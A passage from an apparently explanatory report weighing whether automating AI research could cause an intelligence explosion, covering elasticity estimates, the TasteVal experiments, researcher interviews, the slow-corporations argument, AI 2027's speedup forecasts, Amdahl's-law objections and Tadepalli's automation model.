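The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they relied on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run never changed, so the data can't show what companies do when that number rises or falls. The ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.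 A constant error in the ratio wouldn't bias σ, but a ratio that changed over time would. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, and most are. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gives a σ of 2.30 for computing power and −0.01 for experiments. But in one check, a different way of calculating the price of computing power lowered σ for computing power from 2.58 to 0.89. We should expect a drop if better algorithms count as a further fall in the price, because the companies' response is then smaller relative to the price change. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 means a ceiling of about 300. The standard error is 0.10, so the estimate is also compatible with no ceiling.

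Nobody seems to have produced a better estimate since. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. In October 2026, Tadepalli still cited the findings for the possibility that computing power is a strong complement to labour, and left a full account of its role to future research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* assumes a σ of 1 and gives computing power an exponent of two thirds. This cuts the returns to research to about a third, which is below the level needed for an explosion. A thousand times as much thought would then make research ten times faster, so computing power can be a severe constraint even if it sets no ceiling on the speed of research.

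Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure σ by giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive with people, so a company might use AI labour instead. It could then also test a hundredfold increase in labour, which would make differences in σ much easier to see. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or twice as much of both. But doubling labour gives a speedup between 1.33 and 1.41 for any σ from 0.5 to 1, so the managers' guesses would have to be accurate to within a few percentage points.

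### Choosing better experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how much people and AI models can achieve with a fixed amount of computing power. Its eight tasks resemble small AI research projects, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The participant designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single H100 chip. Each participant gets 40 hours of computing on it, one experiment at a time, and 120 hours overall.

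Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting 2.3 times as much out of its computing power as the experts did. It would typically need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the experts 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, partly because results differed greatly between tasks. An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

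In the CES function, choosing experiments 2.3 times as well has the same effect as having 2.3 times as many chips. It also multiplies the ceiling by 2.3, so at σ = 0.71 the ceiling would rise from 5.7 to 13. Even if thought and experiments were perfect complements, research could go 2.3 times faster, provided there was enough thought to match. A company can therefore get more out of its chips even if σ is low, although we can't infer σ from this result.

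*TasteVal* measures how well participants choose experiments, not how fast they think. A participant who thought for five minutes before each experiment would score the same as one who thought for an hour and chose the same experiments, as long as both finished within 120 hours. So we can't conclude from it that an ordinary researcher at k = 1,000 would do as well as Claude Opus 5.5. The extra thinking time might help them choose better, but they might also spend it elaborating a bad idea.

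Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether more thinking helps, using the older Claude Opus 5.0. The model got more from its computing power at higher reasoning-effort settings. They also made a version that had to write at least 200,000 tokens during an experiment before it could sit idle, unless the experiment finished first. This version read more widely, often predicted results, and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. It got 1.38 times as much from its computing power as the same model at its highest ordinary setting. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have made no difference.

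The tasks were easier to learn from than most research at an AI company, because participants could quickly get a reliable score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models got only about half as much from their computing power as before. That drop wasn't statistically significant, and the human experts didn't try this version. None of the 540 model submissions considered contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions.

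A more direct way for thought to replace an experiment is to predict the result well enough that nobody needs to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments that had already been run. The best models' errors were about halfway between those of a simple guess that each experiment will score the same as the one before it and those of a perfect predictor, which would still make some errors because the results are partly random. On the current trend, models would close 90% of that gap by October 2030. However, they could see the scores of earlier experiments in the same run, so these results are weaker evidence of how well they could predict an experiment unlike any that came before.

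## Thirty copies at thirty times human speed, and an imagined slow company

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to guess what would happen if an AI company's staff all thought 30 times faster than humans. Forethought published their answers a year later.

The researchers imagined that 30 AI copies had replaced each employee. Every copy had that person's skills and thought 30 times faster, giving the company 900 times as much thought. The company had enough extra chips to run the copies, but its computing power for experiments and training kept growing at the usual rate. The interviewers asked how much faster a past project of at least a month would have gone, and how soon the company would make the progress that would normally take three, ten or 30 years.

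| Researcher | Speedup of one past project | Speedup of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 over three years' worth of progress, 2 to 2.5 over ten, 3 over thirty |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 over three years' worth, 2.5 to 3.3 over ten |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 over three years' worth, 5 to 10 over ten |

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts the geometric mean of the overall speedups at 5. If the copies could divide their work perfectly, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 5 when a fifth of the work didn't speed up, and 20 when about a twentieth didn't.

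The researchers also disagreed about how the speedup would change over time. Researcher 4 expected it to fall from 10 to about 3, while Researchers 1 and 5 expected it to rise. One of the five thought the company would soon use up the easy improvements and then need more computing power. Another expected a discovery as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, within three to ten years, and thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work that followed.

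### Bottlenecks and ways round them

Most of the five said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more thought wouldn't help enormously. Another pointed to fields such as robotics and fusion, where AI would have to wait for data from the physical world.

They suggested several ways the copies could get more out of the same chips. The copies could remove bugs, including the kind where someone runs an experiment and then realises the question was misguided. They could also stop experiments early or test ideas on smaller models. Small experiments would gain most, because much of the work in them is writing the code. Large ones have fewer bugs left to remove, since researchers usually try them at small scale first. The copies could also put more work into prompting and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model),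 which need little computing power. Finally, they could earn money to buy more chips.

The researchers disagreed widely about how much these ideas would help. Researcher 5 thought that using smaller experiments wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project by 15% to 20%, while Researcher 3 thought it would make that part ten times faster. One of the five said competent researchers already choose experiments almost as well as possible. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case choosing well would matter a lot.

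The researchers' estimates for the separate ideas don't fit their totals very well. Multiplying Researcher 3's lowest figures gives a speedup of 400, compared with an overall answer of 20. Multiplying Researcher 5's lowest figures gives about 1.5, compared with at least 3. Some mismatch is reasonable, because the ideas overlap and most of the figures cover only experiments. But Davidson and Houlden calculate a geometric mean of 14 from the separate estimates, almost three times the direct answer, so how the interviewers asked the question mattered a lot.

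An average of only five answers doesn't mean much, and this one would be considerably lower without Researcher 3. The interviewers found all five people through their own professional networks, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The answers are also old, and AI now writes most of the code at these companies, so some of the speedup the researchers imagined has presumably happened already.

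*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on a larger sample of 25 researchers, of 182 invited, who were interviewed in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers know the newest systems better, but they work in places that encourage this kind of discussion, so it's hard to say whose view deserves more weight. Field and colleagues didn't ask about 30 copies at 30 times human speed, so their study doesn't check the figures from the five earlier interviews.

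### Three companies with the same computing power

It may be easier to judge what would happen if researchers became slower than if they became faster. Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
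| Their quality | All at the median of a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

We can also picture all three companies with 10 million chips for one calendar year. The year feels like a week to SlowCorp's staff and like 50 years to AutomatedCorp's. SlowCorp does about 15 person-years of work, NormalCorp does 4,000 and AutomatedCorp does 10 million. The factor of 50 includes a factor of three for working around the clock and some gain from better coordination, so AutomatedCorp's pure speed multiplier, k, is below 17.

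Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. AutomatedCorp exceeds NormalCorp in working time by the same factor as NormalCorp exceeds SlowCorp, and in staff numbers by a factor ten times larger. They conclude that AutomatedCorp should improve its algorithms at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times as fast. Someone who expects AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why SlowCorp would lose so much, or argue that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp.

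Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a short version of the same argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They expect AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if today's researchers worked at a tenth of the speed. They take this as a reason to think automation could bring substantial gains.

### Why the loss and the gain can differ

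Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate the unequal effect with wheat. A farm with 100 times less water would grow far less wheat, but 100 times more water wouldn't help much without more land. The CES function shows how large the difference could be for research. Suppose that only the speed of thought changes, by a factor of 50 in either direction, and that thought and computing power start with equal weights.

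| σ | Thought 50 times slower | Thought 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | research 25.5 times slower | 1.96 times faster |
| 0.71 | 14 times slower | 3.5 times faster |
| 0.83 | 10 times slower | 4.9 times faster |
| 1 | 7.1 times slower | 7.1 times faster |
| 2 | 3.1 times slower | 16 times faster |

The two numbers in each row multiply to 50, so the more research would slow down with slower thought, the less it would speed up with faster thought. This is the opposite of what the thought experiment suggests. The thought experiment works if σ is 1 and we are unsure how much weight thought has. Research would then become 3.2 times slower or faster with a weight of 0.3, and 15 times with a weight of 0.7. So even if we knew that SlowCorp would do terribly, we couldn't conclude much about AutomatedCorp without knowing σ, which determines whether fixed computing power caps the speed of research.

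Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that today's companies happen to be at the point where extra thought stops helping. Since AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold, and both computing power and researchers' thinking have remained useful. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than us but have as many chips as we do. The aliens could argue about whether thinking as fast as humans would help them, just as we argue about AutomatedCorp. Unless we have evidence that we are closer to a limit than they are, we should expect similar gains from moving from their speed to ours and from ours to AutomatedCorp's.

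However, a well-run company's spending is some evidence of how much each input limits its output. At σ = 0.71, a 1% increase in thought would raise the aliens' output by 0.83% but ours by only 0.5%, so the aliens should be spending a much larger share of their money on labour. It needn't be a coincidence that both inputs limit our output, because a company that can choose its mix of inputs will tend to end up in that position. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that AI companies can't buy much faster employees at any price, so we may learn little about the value of speed from their spending.

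The history of computing power is also open to dispute, because the number of near-frontier experiments hasn't grown. When a commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* pointed this out, Greenblatt suggested that a company could plan a smaller final model. Using 1,000 times less compute for training would set the company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it could soon make up if it moved 20 times faster. The commenter agreed that this was plausible, but doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, because such small models aren't capable enough to learn to reason.

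Another commenter objected that AI companies have adapted to their current mix of people and chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and does not know how to use them. It can't complete an ordinary training run, which takes longer than a week. If AI research had always had so few people and so many chips, training runs might finish in a day and software might choose many settings that people now choose by hand. That version of SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but much faster than a company that suddenly lost most of its labour.

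This weakens the argument, because a sudden change of inputs hurts a company whether they increase or decrease. If SlowCorp were ten times slower than NormalCorp, and being unprepared accounted for a factor of three, only the remaining factor of 3.3 would indicate AutomatedCorp's gain. AutomatedCorp would also start with unsuitable methods, but its staff would have plenty of time to change them. The commenter could not imagine a well-adapted SlowCorp clearly enough to draw any conclusion from it.

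A third commenter pictured the faster staff as more people with more time to think between experiments, and suspected that this extra thinking has sharply diminishing returns. Researchers learn to choose good experiments mostly by seeing how earlier ones turn out, and a faster mind doesn't see more results per year unless it can run more experiments.

### Why copies can't replace speed

The interviews and the slow-company argument change speed and headcount together, so neither can tell us how much each contributes. Economists often separate them with a parallelisation exponent, λ:

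Effective labour = k × N^λ

N is the number of copies that replace each worker. If λ is 1, the copies divide the work perfectly, and 50 of them do as much as one mind at k = 50. If λ is 0.4, 50 copies do about as much as one mind at k = 5, since 50^0.4 ≈ 4.8. Greenblatt used 0.4 as roughly the harshest penalty he had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software engineering. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 and say they know of no good evidence for any value.

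| Speed to match | Copies needed if λ = 0.6 | Copies needed if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 30 | 290 | 4,900 |
| k = 1,000 | 100,000 | 32 million |

Davidson and Houlden apply this to the scenario from the interviews, using a Cobb–Douglas function that gives thought and computing power equal weights. Thirty copies at human speed make research 30^(0.6 × 0.5) = 2.8 times as fast, and thinking 30 times faster makes it 30^0.5 = 5.5 times as fast. Together they give a speedup of 15 in software, meaning everything except additional computing power. The researchers' direct answers imply about 10, given Davidson and Houlden's assumption that software accounts for half of AI progress. After comparing these figures with other methods, including *AI 2027*'s, they settle on a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32. Since they assume σ = 1, their calculation puts no ceiling on the speedup.

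The penalty for copies doesn't weaken the slow-company argument much. With λ = 0.4, AutomatedCorp's labour is 50 × 4.8 = 239 times NormalCorp's instead of 2,500 times. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour then gives a speedup of 20, which matches the best guess even without counting the better researchers. But Greenblatt doesn't trust that exponent for such large increases.

A fast mind has an advantage over copies because it can do their jobs in turn, while copies can't combine into one fast mind. A mind at k = 30 could spend two minutes of each hour on each of 30 projects, advancing them all at normal human speed, or put all its time into one project and finish it 30 times faster.

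Copies also hinder each other. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) summarises Brooks's law as communication overhead growing with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 50 people form 1,225. One of Forethought's interviewees worried that extra researchers would "just create more work for each other" by having to review each other's code. Copies may also repeat each other's discoveries. A commenter on the slow-company argument suggested that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times.

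### A project with six tasks

Even copies that communicate perfectly have to wait for one another when one task depends on another. Suppose a robotics project has six tasks, which take a person the number of days shown. An arrow from one task to another means the second can't start until the first is finished.

```
design (2) --> simulator (3) --> controller (4) --> report (1)
design (2) --> plotting tools (3) ----------------> report (1)
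design (2) --> manual (2) ------------------------> report (1)
```

The design and the report appear three times in the diagram, but someone does each only once. The work adds up to 15 days, and the longest chain, along the top row, takes ten. If a second person writes the plotting tools and the manual, the project takes ten days. A third person has nothing useful to do, but a faster mind shortens every task in the chain.

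In the last column of the table, a four-day test on a real robot replaces the controller, and people can work on other tasks while it runs.

| Who does the work | All tasks are thinking | With a four-day robot test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 15 days | 11 days |
| 2 people | 10 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 people | 10 days | 10 days |
| 1 mind at k = 30 | 12 hours | 4.2 days |
| 30 minds at k = 30 | 8 hours | 4.2 days |

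When all the tasks are thinking, any number of people at normal speed can do no better than one mind at k = 1.5. The robot test limits the fast minds too, and then adding 29 more saves no time.

An exponent of 0.4 would give 1,000 people a speedup of 16 on this project, but they get only 1.5. The exponent makes more sense for a whole field, where spare workers can start other projects. Another commenter proposed drawing chains like these for AI research, because people who disagree about the speedup often seem to picture chains of different lengths. Greenblatt thought it would be more useful to look at how many people already work in parallel in AI research and at what economists have found elsewhere.

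Splitting up a chain can also make the result worse. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites tests on PlanCraft, a planning task whose steps have to happen in order. Every way of dividing the task among several AI agents gave results 39% to 70% worse than using one agent. Each handover takes effort because the next agent has to work out what the previous one knew.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to using a fixed exponent at all, because any λ above zero implies that enough copies could make research go as fast as we like. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Trammell proposes that a field can use only a limited number of researchers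 at any moment, and that better tools raise the limit. An accurate simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once.

AI copies may have a higher limit than people. A new copy can start with everything another copy knows, whereas a new employee needs months of training. But copies share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that 100 Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

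Trammell also proposes an experiment to measure the limit. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and see how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. To compare copies with speed, they could give one agent 50 hours of working time and 50 agents one hour each, with the same total computing power for experiments in both cases.

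## AI 2027's speedup forecasts and the tasks left over

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. This timeline depends on very large research speedups. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated that people with a fixed supply of chips would need more than a century to get from an AI that codes as well as the best human coder to a superintelligence. With AI doing the research, they expected it to take about a year.

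They divided the century into steps between four milestones.

| Milestone | Research speedup | Time to the next milestone without AI's help | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best human coder's job | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the best human researcher's job | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than any human researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
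| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than people at every cognitive task | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

A speedup of 5 means one week with AI improves a company's algorithms as much as five weeks without it. In the first three milestones, the company can run 30 times as many AI workers as it has researchers, and each finishes tasks 30 times faster than the best person. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure how soon the task is done rather than how fast the AI thinks, so this isn't exactly k = 30.

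### Where the speedups came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that the superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but would hardly speed up waiting for experiments or discussing the results. Most of the gain would come from using chips better. A company normally divides its chips among several projects, because a team that had all of them would leave them idle while it wrote code. If coding takes almost no time, the company can give all its chips to its most valuable project for a while. They guessed that this would make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. They also included lesser gains from running smaller, better-checked and more elaborate experiments, and a reduction because copies of the coder share blind spots. Multiplying these factors gave a speedup of 5.8, and they used 5.

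One calculation for the superhuman AI researcher considers speed alone. If all the researchers at a company worked 30 times faster, each would have a thirtieth of the usual computing power per hour of their own time. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that having a tenth of the computing power would cut their pace to 60% of normal. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that it would cut the pace at a leading AI company to 40%, and that a thirtieth would cut it to 22%. Thirty times the speed at 22% of the pace gives a speedup of about 7, not far from the 5.5 in Davidson and Houlden's calculation.

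AI 2027 then multiplied by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 because every AI would be as good as the best researcher, and roughly halved the result to account for lack of diversity, which gave 26. A second method, which started from Forethought's five interviews, gave 24. Both methods use the same factor of 2.5, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A third method, which multiplied separate guesses as AI 2027 had done for the coder, gave 417, which it rejected as too high.

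The two largest speedups come mainly from better research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. In a survey of eight current and former researchers at AI companies, the median answer was that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the taste of its best researcher instead of its median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland defined the superintelligent AI researcher as twice as far ahead of the best human as the best is ahead of the median. Since 3.25 squared is about 10, they raised the speedup from 25 to 250. For superintelligence they multiplied by another 8, which they had lowered from a higher figure to allow for diminishing returns. A mind that only thinks faster would get neither of these gains, so the figure of 7 is the best guide to its effect.

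### Ten activities out of 200

Steve Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such large speedups are possible only if nearly every detail of research speeds up. Building a model involves collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and evaluating safety. Newman expected some of these activities to be harder to automate than others, and called projecting a 2,000-fold speedup "pricing to perfection".

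A commenter suggested that Amdahl's law could equally mean the forecast is too slow, because human research probably includes some critical step that people are particularly bad at and AI might be good at.

Newman replied with an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but gives little help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so even if everything else took no time, research could go at most 100 times faster.

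The commenter then changed the example so that 199 of the activities each take people a year and the last takes 100 years. An AI that was half as good as people at some of the 199, but 100 times better at the slow one, could do a century's work in two years. Newman replied that no single activity slows human research nearly that much.

Under Amdahl's law, a speedup of 2,000 requires the part that doesn't speed up to be less than 0.05% of the work. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, that is less than one hour. The limit is eight hours for a speedup of 250 and two 40-hour weeks for a speedup of 25.

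### Better experiments instead of faster ones

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of this objection. They imagined a company where researchers spend half their time carrying out experiments, and an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. Amdahl's law seems to limit the speedup to 2, but if each experiment taught the researchers four times as much, they would need only a quarter as many, and research would go at least four times as fast. Amdahl's law doesn't allow for the AI restructuring the work in this way.

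Newman accepted that choosing better experiments could make up for some slow steps, but not for others, such as cleaning a dataset. Newman also expected AI to learn to carry out experiments long before it learned to choose them well. Lifland saw early signs that research taste could be automated, and Jaffe and Sherburn's later tests of Claude Opus 5.5 partly support that view.

According to *When Decades Become Days*, another analysis of the forecast, a speedup of 2,500 could come from choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times more from each, avoiding mistakes that waste half of them, and using 25 times less computing power for each one. Any one of these gains would be remarkable. Multiplying them also assumes they don't overlap, and when Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied separate gains for the superhuman AI researcher, they got 17 times the figure they finally chose.

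A mind that was only faster would find this even harder. It could think longer about each experiment, but a commenter on Newman's post expected sharply diminishing returns from that, as did the commenter on the slow-company argument.

### Milestones that leave nothing out

Greenblatt instead replied that each milestone should be read as describing "the weakest bottlenecking capability". On this reading, a superhuman AI researcher has to be at least as good as the best people at whatever would otherwise hold research up. If ten of Newman's 200 activities still need people, the company hasn't reached the milestone, and the forecast speedup of 25 doesn't apply.

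Greenblatt also pointed out that the AIs in the forecast are 30 times faster than people. Even if they were no better than people at the ten activities, and running more copies did not help, they would finish those activities 30 times sooner. This raises Newman's limit from 100 to 3,000, but an overall speedup of 2,000 would still require the other 99% of the work to go about 6,000 times faster.

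Newman had pictured AIs that couldn't do the ten activities competently, in which case speed would be little use. Newman had also taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, rather than everyone whose work improves a model. After this exchange, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit the speedup once AI had reached one of the milestones.

Newman still found the largest speedups hard to believe, because AI would have to achieve them with nearly fixed supplies of chips, outside data and human experts. It was also unclear how fast AI would improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check. Newman knew of no public list of everything that goes into making a new model. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has since sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but has published only the overall shares.

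Greenblatt agreed that computing power could be a serious limit, and thought the forecast's speedups were too high. But Greenblatt also thought that much better taste and flawless execution could make the same computing power more than 100 times as useful. That estimate is an extrapolation from a guess that the median employee of an AI company is ten times worse at using computing power than the best one.

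The definition also doesn't cover everything a company has to wait for. Lifland said the milestones include whatever researchers and engineers do at AI companies, but thought data collection should be treated separately. Another commenter pointed out that technicians have to replace broken chips and faulty cables during a large training run. Chan and colleagues note that runs can last three months or more, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the last step, from superintelligent researcher to superintelligence, is about two months. To finish that step in two months, the company would need much shorter runs or would have to keep improving a model it had already trained.

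### When AI could do the last task

Defining the milestones this way answers Newman's objection but makes them harder to reach. If a superhuman AI researcher has to do all 200 activities, it can't exist until AI has learned the hardest one. Greenblatt concluded that Newman's real disagreement with the forecast was over how long people would take to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher.

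Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate for this was four years, based largely on judgement. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, a 25% chance that the remaining skills would take about two years to train, and a 60% chance that they would take about five. They expected few skills to lag far behind the others. Lifland thought that coding projects that take people months are nearly as vague and hard to check as other research, so an AI that could do them would probably be good at most other things too. Greenblatt thought a superhuman researcher would probably have to match human experts at basically everything except vision.

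Amdahl's law still matters before the milestone, because weaker AIs have to do the research that leads to it. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the speedup would rise smoothly from 5 to 25, reaching about 11 at the halfway point. If people had to do a tenth of the work until nearly the end, and no other work could substitute for that tenth, the speedup would stay below 10 until then and the milestone would arrive later.

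The forecast dates have changed several times. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), all the forecasts gave a substantial chance of a superhuman coder by 2027. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that, with Lifland's median settings, the original model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and its replacement put it in December 2031. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

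METR's October 2026 assessment found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that AI was not yet making research five times faster. METR's earlier forecast, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), leaves 1% of AI R&D unautomated, which is as large as the ten activities in Newman's example.

### A ceiling that rises with automation

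Tadepalli's model shows how much that last 1% would matter. AI can do a share α of research tasks, weighted by the human working time they need, and only people can do the remaining 1 − α. The tasks are complements, so σ is below 1.

Suppose the company has L researchers and unlimited AI labour. The automated tasks no longer hold anything up, so all the researchers move to the remaining ones. If 1% of tasks remain, each gets 100 times as much human labour as before. Using the CES function, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

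Research effort = [(1 − α) × (L/(1 − α))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The automated tasks add nothing inside the brackets, because ρ is negative and an unlimited amount raised to a negative power is zero. Without AI, the research effort would be L. Dividing by L gives the largest possible increase:

Ceiling = (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

When σ = 0, this is 1/(1 − α), which is Amdahl's law.

| Share of tasks only people can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
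|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

Newman's limit of 100 therefore assumes that doing more of the other tasks can't make up for any of the remaining 1%. But it might make up for some of it. For example, if only people could judge whether a model's stories were good, AI might choose the most informative pairs of stories for them to compare, so that each judgement taught the company more. At σ = 0.61, moving all the researchers to the 1% still accounts for a factor of 100, and the vast increase in other work accounts for the remaining factor of 1,340.

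It's hard to say how far this could go, because no one has estimated σ between AI and human labour in AI research. Tadepalli's value of 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy and may be no better a guide than the factory estimates.

Reaching these ceilings also takes a huge amount of AI labour, because total research effort in Tadepalli's model can never exceed the sum of human and AI labour. In the next table, the human-only share stays at 1%, and AI labour is given as the number of human researchers who would do the same amount of work.

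| AI labour for each human researcher | Research effort at σ = 0 | Research effort at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 times as much | 101 times as much |
| 1,000 | 100 | 960 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 7,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 92,000 |

*AI 2027* forecasts 30 AI copies for each human researcher, working at 30 times human speed. They would supply the labour of 900 researchers for each human one. At σ = 0.61, this would raise research effort by a factor of about 870, so the 1% of tasks the AIs couldn't do would reduce the gain only slightly. At σ = 0, the same 1% would limit the gain to a factor of 100. Progress would speed up by less than research effort in both cases, because researchers duplicate each other's work and new ideas become harder to find.

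As AI learns to do more tasks, the share that only humans can do shrinks and the ceiling on the speedup rises. Tadepalli estimates how fast this happens using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes 50% of the time. The horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

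If people still did 10% of the work, one doubling would cut their share to about 4%. The ceiling would rise from 10 to 25 at σ = 0, and from 370 to about 3,800 at σ = 0.61. A ceiling calculated from the tasks AI can't do today could therefore be far too low within a year. But if the last few tasks were much harder than METR's trend suggests, the ceiling would stop rising.

Raising the maximum possible speedup doesn't alone make research much faster. If the company has a fixed number of chips and its AI needs as much computing power as before, automating more tasks means the same AI workers have to cover more tasks. Progress also depends on how much useful work the AI does with each unit of computing power.

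### Explosive progress in 49% of simulations

Tadepalli uses the model to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no extra chips or human researchers. This requires both the ceiling and the supply of AI labour to at least double each time the total research effort so far doubles. If the ceiling rises too slowly, the tasks left to people eventually limit progress, and if AI labour grows too slowly, the company never gets close to the ceiling.

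With Tadepalli's central estimates, each doubling of past research effort multiplies the ceiling by about 11, far more than enough, but the supply of AI labour by only about 2.1, just above the doubling it needs. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both grow fast enough, so progress becomes explosive | 49% |
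| AI labour grows too slowly | 37% |
| The ceiling rises too slowly | 7% |
| Both grow too slowly | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak and too old. The finding that AI labour is the tighter limit is more robust, as it held in 80% of the simulations. The rate at which AI becomes more efficient explains 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Estimates of this rate range from a 3.2-fold improvement in one year to a 2.6-fold improvement over 11 years. The lower estimate counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale.

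By contrast, σ explains 2% of the uncertainty, although it can change the ceiling for a 1% human share from 100 to 134,000. Even at σ = 0, with the other inputs at their central values, the ceiling would rise about 2.5 times for each doubling of past research effort. So Amdahl's law could limit research at every moment without preventing an explosion, if AI kept taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

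There is little evidence for that condition. Tadepalli's estimate of 60% comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If the calculation includes every task longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work. If σ is also 0, the ceiling would rise too slowly for an explosion.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most research, with automatic scoring and clear goals. Tadepalli treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard for AI, which doesn't address Newman's worry about messy tasks. Chan and colleagues agree that fast enough automation could overcome the hard tasks, but say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they will slow research.

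A larger omission is the computing power that experiments need. Tadepalli's model includes only the chips that run AI researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop an explosion. It also treats an AI with better research taste than any human as only a more efficient worker, and it always leaves some tasks to people. It therefore can't describe the last two milestones in *AI 2027*, where the largest speedups come from superhuman taste and AI does all the research.

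### Bottlenecks in the later models

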